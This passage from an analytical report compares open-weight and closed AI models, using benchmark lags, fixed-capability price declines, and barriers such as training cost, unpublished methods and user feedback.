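A lag of 64 days is also shorter than the three months Epoch AI allows for a training run. Moonshot probably had much of the work under way before Fable 5.1 went on sale, so it cannot have copied everything from the finished product. Labs that read the same research and buy similar chips often reach similar results without copying each other.

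Raschka's figures for other models don't fall steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026.

These comparisons use the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate based on item response theory, a method from exam scoring. In the simplest version, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Choosing the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results puts models on one scale, even if they took different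 tests. A shared scale is useful because a test stops separating good models once they all score near 100%.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the capabilities index, between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured the gap for each day by finding the last date on which no closed model was clearly better than the best open-weight model available that day. Its earlier study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months, or 7 points.

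The result depends heavily on what counts as "clearly better". Because scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the results. They counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a higher score outright would have raised the average lag to six months. That increase is larger than the difference between the two studies, so the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing.

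Releases are also far apart, so any single estimate of the lag is imprecise. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. It beat GPT-5 (150.0), which was then eight months old, but fell short of Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old.

### Has the catch-up time halved?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new era. They divide the history of language models into three eras and choose separate benchmarks for each, because a test that was informative in 2023 is far too easy in 2026. They set the era's best result on each benchmark to 100, scale the other models' results to match, and average across the benchmarks. Then they measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each era.

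The last column shows their catch-up times divided by the average time between frontier releases. The 17 months began in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.

| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Catch-up time | Interval between frontier releases | Catch-up time in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
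| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 days | 3.6 |

The catch-up time fell in each era, but the most recent drop was only about 30% if GPT-5.2 is the model to match. The leading labs also released new models more often, so rivals are still at least as many frontier releases behind as they were in 2024. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had been selling the better Opus 4.6 for more than two months and had released Opus 4.7 four days earlier.

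The halving also depends on when R1 is judged to have caught up with o1-preview. On the benchmarks of Cloutier and colleagues, the original R1 of January 2025 scored 12 points below o1-preview, and an updated version closed the gap in May. On the index that Raschka used, the original R1 had already matched o1-preview, 130 days after o1-preview's release. If the table used 130 days, the catch-up time would have fallen by three-quarters between the first two eras and then stopped falling.

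### Why different tests give different lags

GLM-5.2 is a good test case because many groups have measured it. Z.ai, the current name of Zhipu, released it on 16 June 2026 and placed its coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, puts it level with GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index, another general measure from Artificial Analysis. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests for *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's skill at cyberattacks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

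| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| Intelligence Index, in yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks, CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Agentic tasks, Cloutier and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
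| Long simulated cyberattacks, AISI | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Developers' own results give the shortest estimates of the lag, as happened with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April. DeepSeek's figures put the model level with closed models about two months old, but CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the difference.

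V4 Pro did well on familiar public tests. It scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 92% for Opus 4.6, and 90% on GPQA, compared with 91%. But it scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and 46% to 63% on a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen.

Questions from public benchmarks can end up in the training data by accident, and Cloutier and colleagues think a developer can also easily build practice tasks that closely resemble the test. Either way, the score rises by more than the model's ability to do other work of the same kind. Closed labs' scores can be inflated in these ways too, but Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and warns that its four-month average may therefore be too short. It adds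 that distilled models may be especially prone to inflated scores.

A forum study of 17 benchmarks, with about 110 comparisons, found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. But private tests can underrate Chinese models. To keep the questions secret, testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers the score.

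A customer's own code and documents are also private, so the longer lags are probably a better guide to how long a lab keeps its lead in paid work, though no one has measured that directly.

The trend also depends on the tests. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) read CAISI's results for V4 Pro as showing a widening gap. Two months later, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 only six months behind. AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks had narrowed from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months for the models it tested in 2026.

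AISI's figure combines two kinds of test. One is 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill and attempted five times. The other is a set of simulated company networks, including one where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open-weight models were further behind on the long attacks. AISI treats that as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either the skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a plan.

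In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, lagged the leading models on them by 6 to 7 months. This is at the long end of AISI's range, perhaps because the leaders had just made an unusual jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend on an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks. AISI had warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would match that jump as quickly. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, so the longer lags are not confined to cyber tasks.

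### What a lag in months leaves out

These studies measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but its developer has usually had the model for some time. OpenAI finished GPT-4's training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of about 114 days for Fable 5, assuming Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February 2026. The top labs' technical lead may therefore be several months longer than the published lags. The release date is still the right starting point for questions about income, because a lab earns nothing from customers for a model it hasn't released, though it can use the model to speed up its own research.

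A constant lag can also hide a growing difference in what the models can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the research group METR on the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and their limit was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, the closed models had been at the open-weight level 4.4 months earlier:

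5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

If open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and the best closed model can do 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can do tasks of about 7 hours. Once both task lengths have doubled, to 24 and 14 hours, the lag is still 4.4 months, but the difference has grown from 5 hours to 10. If progress among closed models sped up to a doubling every four months, the same lag would mean that the best closed model could do tasks more than twice as long as the best open-weight model could.

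Eight months can make a large difference in CAISI's ratings, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro may be useless to a company that wants to leave a model to work unsupervised, even though it is only eight months behind.

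Partial credit can hide a similar difference. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) scored models on how far they got in turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never gained full control of the target program, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the 32-step network attack, K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

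The lag also varies with the kind of work. Mozilla found K3 level with or ahead of closed models at building website interfaces, and almost level at command-line work. K3 trailed Fable 5 by 92 rating points at professional knowledge work, which means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. A lab may therefore lose its lead in one market months before it does in another.

### The forecast of parity for 3 December 2026

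In June 2026 the engineer Dborin published *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), which fitted a straight line to the lag on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December. The title was partly a joke. Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Much of the improvement on the main index came from coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two. The lag had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks.

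The gap had not closed by 3 December. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Progress Index that day and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Raschka found left it 93 days behind. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release a month earlier. If the gap had fallen in a straight line from ten months in December 2024 to zero in December 2026, it would have been under two weeks by then.

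This test is imperfect because the forecast and the result use different indices. Artificial Analysis has also rebuilt the Intelligence Index since June. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, including 657 private office-automation tasks. But a three-month gap is too large for the change of index to explain.

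The trend in how long rivals take to match a leading model depends heavily on where the trend line starts. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb puts the widest gap at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and a line that starts there falls steeply. On the Progress Index, the gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, so a line between them is nearly flat. The forum study found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

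In Mozilla's figures, the task length of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, the two would be level about 11 months after the September 2026 report. But a follower can improve faster than the leader while it is catching up and then slow down as it gets close. Distillation and imitation only work while someone else is ahead, so a lab that wants to draw level has to close the remaining gap with its own research and computing.

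## How fast the price of a given capability falls

By the best recent estimates, the lowest cost of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. Other studies of AI prices report yearly falls as small as 7% or as large as 900-fold, mostly because they measure different prices. Which price is measured matters for the debt, because the price of last year's capability can fall sharply while labs still charge as much per token as before.

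### How to build a fixed-capability price

To measure how fast the price of a given capability falls, researchers choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a trend to those prices. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks in 2025. One series starts from GPT-4, which scored 33% on the science test GPQA.

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% on GPQA | Price per million tokens |
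|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The usual trend line assumes that the price falls by the same factor, F, every year:

Price after t years = starting price ÷ Fᵗ

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, which is easy to fit. The factor also gives the half-life, the time in which the price halves:

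Half-life in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln F

A fivefold annual fall halves the price in about 5.2 months, and a tenfold fall halves it in about 3.6.

The first and last prices in the table imply that the price fell by a factor of about 26 a year. Epoch AI's line, fitted to all six points, gives a factor of 40. The two differ because prices fell unevenly, by a factor of 115 in the six months to May 2024 and then hardly at all for the rest of the year. The rate also depends on the test. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell by a factor of only about 16 a year. A score of 33% on GPQA is not much better than guessing, so a small model could reach it without matching GPT-4 at anything else.

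Epoch AI's estimates of how fast prices fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and the figures near the top come from short series. Across four models released between May and December 2024, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA fell from $7.50 to $0.12. Extended from those seven months to a full year, the fitted line gives a fall of nearly 900-fold. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

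### Estimates of 5 to 13 times a year

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced the whole test instead of the token. For each model they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price that any provider charged for it. This corrects for models that are cheap per token but write a great deal. They then fitted an equation to prices from April 2024 to October 2025:

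log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a constant score, so cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The researchers dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a buyer would have no reason to choose it.

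The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA and 11.7 a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, the estimated factor was 4.7, but this estimate rests on 13 data points. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data for software, the most valuable use of these models, are compatible with no fall in cost.

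Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They say this is far below Epoch AI's upper figures because they counted the extra tokens that newer models use, left out the first years of the market, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates a fall of 5 to 10 times a year, "very roughly". It treats Epoch AI's earlier range as poor evidence because that study did not account for reasoning models and used tests that developers may have trained their models for. It also suggests that the trend could slow, because a model probably needs some minimum number of parameters to do general agentic work well, and heavily distilled models tend to be brittle outside the tests.

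In September, a larger study by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost per question fell by 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. It fell more slowly for games, by a factor of 7 to 10 a year, and faster for mathematics, by a factor of 16 to 19. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) dates the trend from 2023 and finds that the decline is faster than any on record for electricity, computing power, batteries or DNA sequencing.

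The most quoted example from this study is an unusually fast price drop. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. The price fell by a factor of about 80 a year, six times the average.

Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. They initially fall 66% a quarter (a factor of 75 a year), halving in about two months. Two years later they fall 32% a quarter (a factor of 4.7 a year) and take more than five months to halve. At the initial pace, the price of a new capability falls by about four-fifths in five months, which is roughly how long open-weight models take to match it. Roodman and Bye suggest that a lab can charge a premium for a new capability only briefly, before competition and better technology remove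 it.

Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they grouped models by score. On GPQA, the price fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest-scoring group and by a factor of 1.7 per year in the lowest.

### Hardware, algorithms and margins

The price of a capability can fall because chips do more computation per dollar, software needs less computation to produce the same answer, or sellers accept a smaller profit. A lab can easily afford price cuts from the first two, because they also reduce its own costs, but a smaller profit leaves it less money for rent.

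Gundlach and colleagues separate these causes by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. Competition among the companies that host an open-weight model should bring its price close to the cost of supplying it. If so, the price trend for open-weight models reflects falling costs, and any extra fall among models in general reflects shrinking margins. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they then remove the effect of hardware, using an earlier estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, which is a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43.

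The factors in each row multiply to give the total. The last column is the trend for all models divided by the trend for open-weight ones.

| Benchmark | Total fall per year | Hardware | Algorithms | Margins and anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 5.3 times | 1.43 | 3.2 | 1.15 |
| AIME | 11.7 times | 1.43 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Better algorithms cut the price about threefold a year on both tests, and better hardware cuts it much less. The contribution of margins is very uncertain. On AIME, the 90% interval for the yearly fall in price is 5- to 26-fold for all models and 2- to 11-fold for open-weight models, so the true rates could easily be equal.

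Suppose a lab charges $10 for a capability that costs it $2 to supply, and its costs fall at the open-weight pace, to 43 cents after a year. If its price fell at the GPQA rate, it would then charge $1.88, and its gross margin would slip from 80% to 77%. If its price fell at the AIME rate, it would charge 86 cents, and its margin would drop to 50%. In either case, it would have to sell several times as much of that capability to bring in the same revenue.

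The threefold figure for algorithms is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues used a different test and estimated that prices for open-weight models fell by a factor of 3 to 12 a year, depending on the method. The approach also assumes that hosts charge close to cost, but some may charge more for faster answers and others may sell at a loss to win customers. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, raised the same problem about the whole market, arguing that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy.

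According to the earlier analysis, the savings from algorithms have two main sources. The first is that models now need fewer active parameters, those used for each token, to reach a given quality. Distillation helps with this, as does mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. DeepSeek used this design in a model with 671 billion parameters so that only 37 billion are active for each token, which cuts the computation per token about 18-fold. The second source is a lower cost per active parameter. In speculative sampling, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one.

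These savings can continue for as long as researchers find better methods, but margins can fall only until the price reaches cost. According to the earlier analysis, competition caused much of the 100-fold to 1,000-fold price decline in Epoch AI's 2025 study. If so, part of that decline was a one-off.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) provides some direct evidence of such an episode. Du tested a series of token prices for a change in trend and found the strongest break in May 2024. That month, OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4, and DeepSeek offered its V2 model at 14 cents. Du searched for the date with the strongest break, so the reported p-value of 0.005 overstates the strength of the evidence. But the price differences are large, and Gundlach and colleagues noticed the same irregularity in their data.

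The price of reasoning models also fell. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and in early 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 for R1. Du attributes most of the difference to market power, since no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. This argument holds only if DeepSeek was making a profit at that price.

### Why some estimates are so much lower

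Du's own estimates of the decline in price are far lower than those of Epoch AI or Gundlach and colleagues. Du sorted 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers and fitted a trend to each. On those trends, prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, which means they fell by a factor of 1.9 and 1.6 a year, respectively. For flagship models, those priced above $5 per million input tokens, time explained only 3% of the variation in price.

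Du's half-lives measure how the going rate within each tier changes as the models in it improve, not how fast the price of a fixed capability falls. Du defined the tiers mainly by price, with economy models costing less than $0.50 and mid-priced ones between $0.50 and $5. When GPT-4's abilities became available for 10 cents, they moved from the flagship tier to the economy tier, so the tier trends leave out most of that price drop.

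Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, explains much of the disagreement by applying several methods to the same 21,024 posted prices. A matched-model index follows the price of each existing model from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026 it fell by only 7% a year. A hedonic index instead uses a regression to estimate how price depends on capability, and tracks what a model of constant capability would cost:

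log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

The price of a constant capability, as measured by the month effects, fell by about 40% a year (95% confidence interval 10% to 59%).

New models accounted for the whole difference. The average posted price rose by about 7% a year, but the models on sale became much more capable. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when the models entering the index included DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano.

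*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* describes the same pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. The quality-adjusted price there fell by about 70% a year, again because of new models. Developers of closed models changed the posted price of an existing version in only 4.8% of months, so a customer who stays with an old model gets almost none of the saving.

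| Source | Price measured | Fall per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest token from a model that reaches a score | 9 to 900 times | 1.2 to 3.8 months |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost per question at a given score | 13 times | 3.2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5 to 10 times | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Token on OpenRouter, adjusted for quality | 3.3 times | 7 months |
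| Du, economy tier | List price of an input token | 1.9 times | 13 months |
| Zhu, hedonic index | Token from an average listing, adjusted for quality | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Du, middle tier | List price of an input token | 1.6 times | 19 months |
| Zhu, matched models | List price of an existing model | 1.07 times | About 10 years |

The studies near the top track the cheapest model that can do a given task, while Zhu's hedonic index weights every listing equally, including expensive ones that few people use. A version of the index limited to 56 models with usage records from 2025 fell sevenfold a year, or 21-fold when Zhu weighted each model by the tokens it handled. The subset is small and the intervals are wide, but the difference suggests that buyers moved towards the models with the best prices.

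Six of the benchmarks behind Zhu's capability scale showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Excluding them barely changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated price fall from 40% to 29% a year and widened the uncertainty interval enough to include zero.

Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest token from any model above a fixed level of capability, which is close to what Epoch AI measured in 2025. That price fell by a factor of only 1.6 or 2.3 a year, depending on the level, compared with Roodman and Bye's factor of 13. Roodman and Bye's estimate covers a longer period and counts savings from models that need fewer tokens per question. Small models may also do better on a single benchmark than on Zhu's combination of many. Nobody has yet shown how much of the gap each of these differences explains. Zhu's data on cost per task include only 14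 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, too few to confirm or refute its findings.

Most of these figures also describe the past better than the present. Zhu's hedonic index did not fall between January and July 2026, though seven months is short for an index that moves in steps. Of the 203 models that Zhu could price in both July and August, 72% kept the same price.

CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a consultancy's blog post from August 2026, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It uses Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task to estimate that a given level of intelligence costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier, and that the decline is accelerating. Zhu's list prices could have stayed flat while the cost per task fell if new models used fewer tokens.

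### Price per token and cost per task

The average price customers pay per token can stay flat while the price of every given capability falls sharply, because the average also depends on which models customers choose. Suppose a lab's best model costs $10 per million tokens this year. Next year the lab sells a better model for $10 and a small model as good as the old one for $1. If every customer upgrades to the better model, the average price is still $10, even though the old capability now costs a tenth as much. If they all choose the small model, the average falls to $1.

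Gundlach and colleagues found that people testing models had generally upgraded to newer ones. The cost of running a benchmark, unadjusted for score, stayed constant or rose over the period they studied, and a full run of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars on some models. Newer models were larger and produced longer reasoning, which used up the savings from cheaper computation.

Providers of reasoning models charge for the model's intermediate working as well as its answer. Reinforcement learning trains the model to use that extra text well, for example to try an approach, check the result and start again. Harder tasks also need more steps, such as opening files, running programs and reading the output. A model priced at $10 per million tokens that writes 2,000 tokens costs 2 cents per task. One priced at $2 per million that writes 20,000 tokens costs 4 cents, twice as much despite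 the lower price per token.

The cost of a task can also fall while the price per token rises. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Epoch AI calculates that the total cost fell about threefold. Since the number of tokens fell by a factor of nearly nine, each token must have cost almost three times as much. A matched-model index would have missed this saving, and an index of token prices would have risen.

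In an earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of input tokens was falling almost twice as fast as that of output tokens. Reading long documents has therefore become cheaper more quickly than long reasoning has.

For a company that buys AI to get work done, the cost of a completed task is the most useful measure but the hardest to obtain. Unlike a benchmark question with a known answer, real work may need several attempts, an automatic check and someone to approve the result. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article expected the decline to be much slower once these costs are included. That seems likely, because the cost of staff time does not fall 13-fold each year.

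### Old capabilities and new models

The evidence suggests that prices for capabilities already on sale fall steeply, even on cautious assumptions. If a price falls threefold a year, roughly the rate Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms alone, it falls 243-fold over a five-year lease. At 4.7 times a year, the rate Roodman and Bye measured for capabilities two years old, it falls about 2,300-fold. A lab could pay its rent in the last year of such a lease by selling what it sold in the first only if the volume grew almost as much as the price fell.

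The leading labs cause part of this fall. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier developers also keep making each level of performance cheaper. The fall in price from o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna supports this, since OpenAI made both. A customer could get the same science answers for far less money without leaving OpenAI, but OpenAI would earn much less from that customer unless it sold them many more answers or a better model.

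A fixed-capability price series doesn't show what a lab can charge for a capability that nobody has sold before, because the series begins only when some model first reaches the chosen score. Du found almost no trend in flagship prices, and Zhu notes that new models tend to launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass.

However, Zhu's regressions suggest that the premium for quality has shrunk. The coefficient β measures how much price rises with capability at a given date. In the 13 months to February 2025, one standard deviation of extra capability multiplied the list price by about 3.5. In the 13 months to July 2026, it multiplied the price by about 1.9. With Zhu's more conservative treatment of measurement error, the multiple fell from 2.2 to 1.6. These are list prices, and large customers often negotiate discounts that do not appear in public records.

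## What makes frontier models harder to copy

A lab can charge extra for a new capability only until rivals offer it too, so anything that delays them adds to the income the lab uses to pay its rent. Several barriers could delay rivals, but so far a very large difference in spending has given the leading labs only a short lead.

### What ten times the computing buys

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. Open-weight models still stayed within a few months of the leading models. Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI found that the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

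Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that he and many other experts had expected a growing gap. Nathan Lambert builds open models at Ai2, a research institute, and is one of their best-known advocates. His tentative explanation is that a model's performance rises with the logarithm of the computing behind it:

Score = a + b × log₁₀(computing)

Every tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points, b. A lab that outspends a rival ten to one is therefore b points ahead, and it stays b points ahead if both raise their spending at the same rate. How many months that lead is worth depends on how fast the leader is moving:

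Lag in months = 12 × log(gap in computing) ÷ log(yearly growth in computing)

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* says that the computing used for frontier training grows four- to fivefold a year. If better methods also roughly double what that computing can achieve each year, effective computing grows about tenfold a year, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's effective computing is 12 months behind. The measured lag is shorter, probably because followers copy. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold. If it narrows the gap by a factor of four, the remaining 2.5-fold gap amounts to a lag of 4.8 months, which is close to what researchers have measured.

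The inputs are rough, so the match is partly luck. But the formula helps compare the barriers, because some widen the gap in computing and others stop followers from narrowing it.

### The cost of training and experiments

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* puts the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at $4 million to $5 million, GPT-4 in 2023 at $60 million to $100 million, and GPT-4.5 in early 2025 at about $500 million. Labs also use more of their computing power for experiments that test which methods work than for final training runs.

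A follower often has a rough idea of the method, so it can skip many of these experiments and spend less on approaches that fail. It also trains its model later, with better software. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much computing as OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* goes further and concludes that the cost of training was never a lasting barrier. DeepSeek reported a cost of under $6 million for R1, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2024 that training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. The comparison is misleading because DeepSeek's figure covers the final training runs but not the earlier experiments, and R1 matched a model from 2024, not the much larger ones Amodei had in mind.

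Amazon's experience suggests that money alone isn't enough to match frontier models either. *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the company expects to make $220 billion in capital investments in 2026, so it is not short of computing power. Yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the leaders when it came out in December, compared with 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. However, Amazon may have given Ergo only a small share of its chips, and one model is weak evidence.

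Some inventions also benefit large labs more than small ones. For example, the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, saves more computing as models grow. Tight budgets push smaller labs to look for savings, but Epoch AI doubts that they find new methods faster than the leading labs.

### Unpublished methods and unreleased models

The leading labs publish little about how they train their best models. Open-weight developers also withhold details. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases, and none included the full recipe for its training data. A rival that downloads one of these models therefore still lacks some of what it needs to build a successor.

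Such secrets have not lasted long. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one lab develops a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did. Llama 2, the first open-weight model to approach the frontier, scored 35.8 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo on their scale. When reasoning models arrived, R1 started only 12.1 points behind. Lambert points out that Silicon Valley researchers also discuss technical secrets with friends after work. He thinks Chinese labs benefit even more from openly building on each other's inventions.

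A lab can keep its best model to itself, or sell it only to chosen customers. Rivals without access to the model cannot distil it, and the lab can still use it to develop the next one. But an unreleased model earns nothing from customers, so a lab with rent to pay can't hold back its best product for long, especially if another lab is about to release something similar.

### Learning from users

Labs increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning on realistic tasks. Users of coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex constantly supply such tasks. A programmer may accept, edit or reject the model's change, and a lab can turn these reactions into rewards for training. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area that closed labs can dominate, in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an article for his newsletter Interconnects.

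Developers who give their models away will find this hard to match, because other companies then serve much of the traffic and see the results. One such host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is twice the volume OpenAI sold to programmers and businesses through its API at the end of March. The developers of the models on Fireworks may learn little or nothing from that use.

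So far the evidence for a feedback advantage is indirect. Lambert finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores, and open-weight models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. An advantage from real use could explain both findings, but so could inflated benchmark scores. In February, Lambert listed user data among the advantages that had produced only "relatively fine margins". He also expected open models to stay closest in coding, where public code is plentiful and computers can check the answers. That fits poorly with his later prediction, since closed labs collect most of this feedback through coding tools.

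This advantage also lasts only as long as the lab keeps its users. DeepSeek and Moonshot sell access to their own models and can learn from their customers in the same way.

### AI that speeds up research

Labs use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If this speeds up the leaders' research but not their rivals', the rivals fall further behind every month. Suppose open-weight models are four months behind, and the leading labs start to progress 25% faster while everyone else continues at the old pace. The lag would be 5.6 months after one year and 8 months after two.

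The change in the first year would be hard to detect because estimates of the lag differ by several months between tests. The stable lag of the past few years therefore doesn't rule out a modest advantage of this kind.

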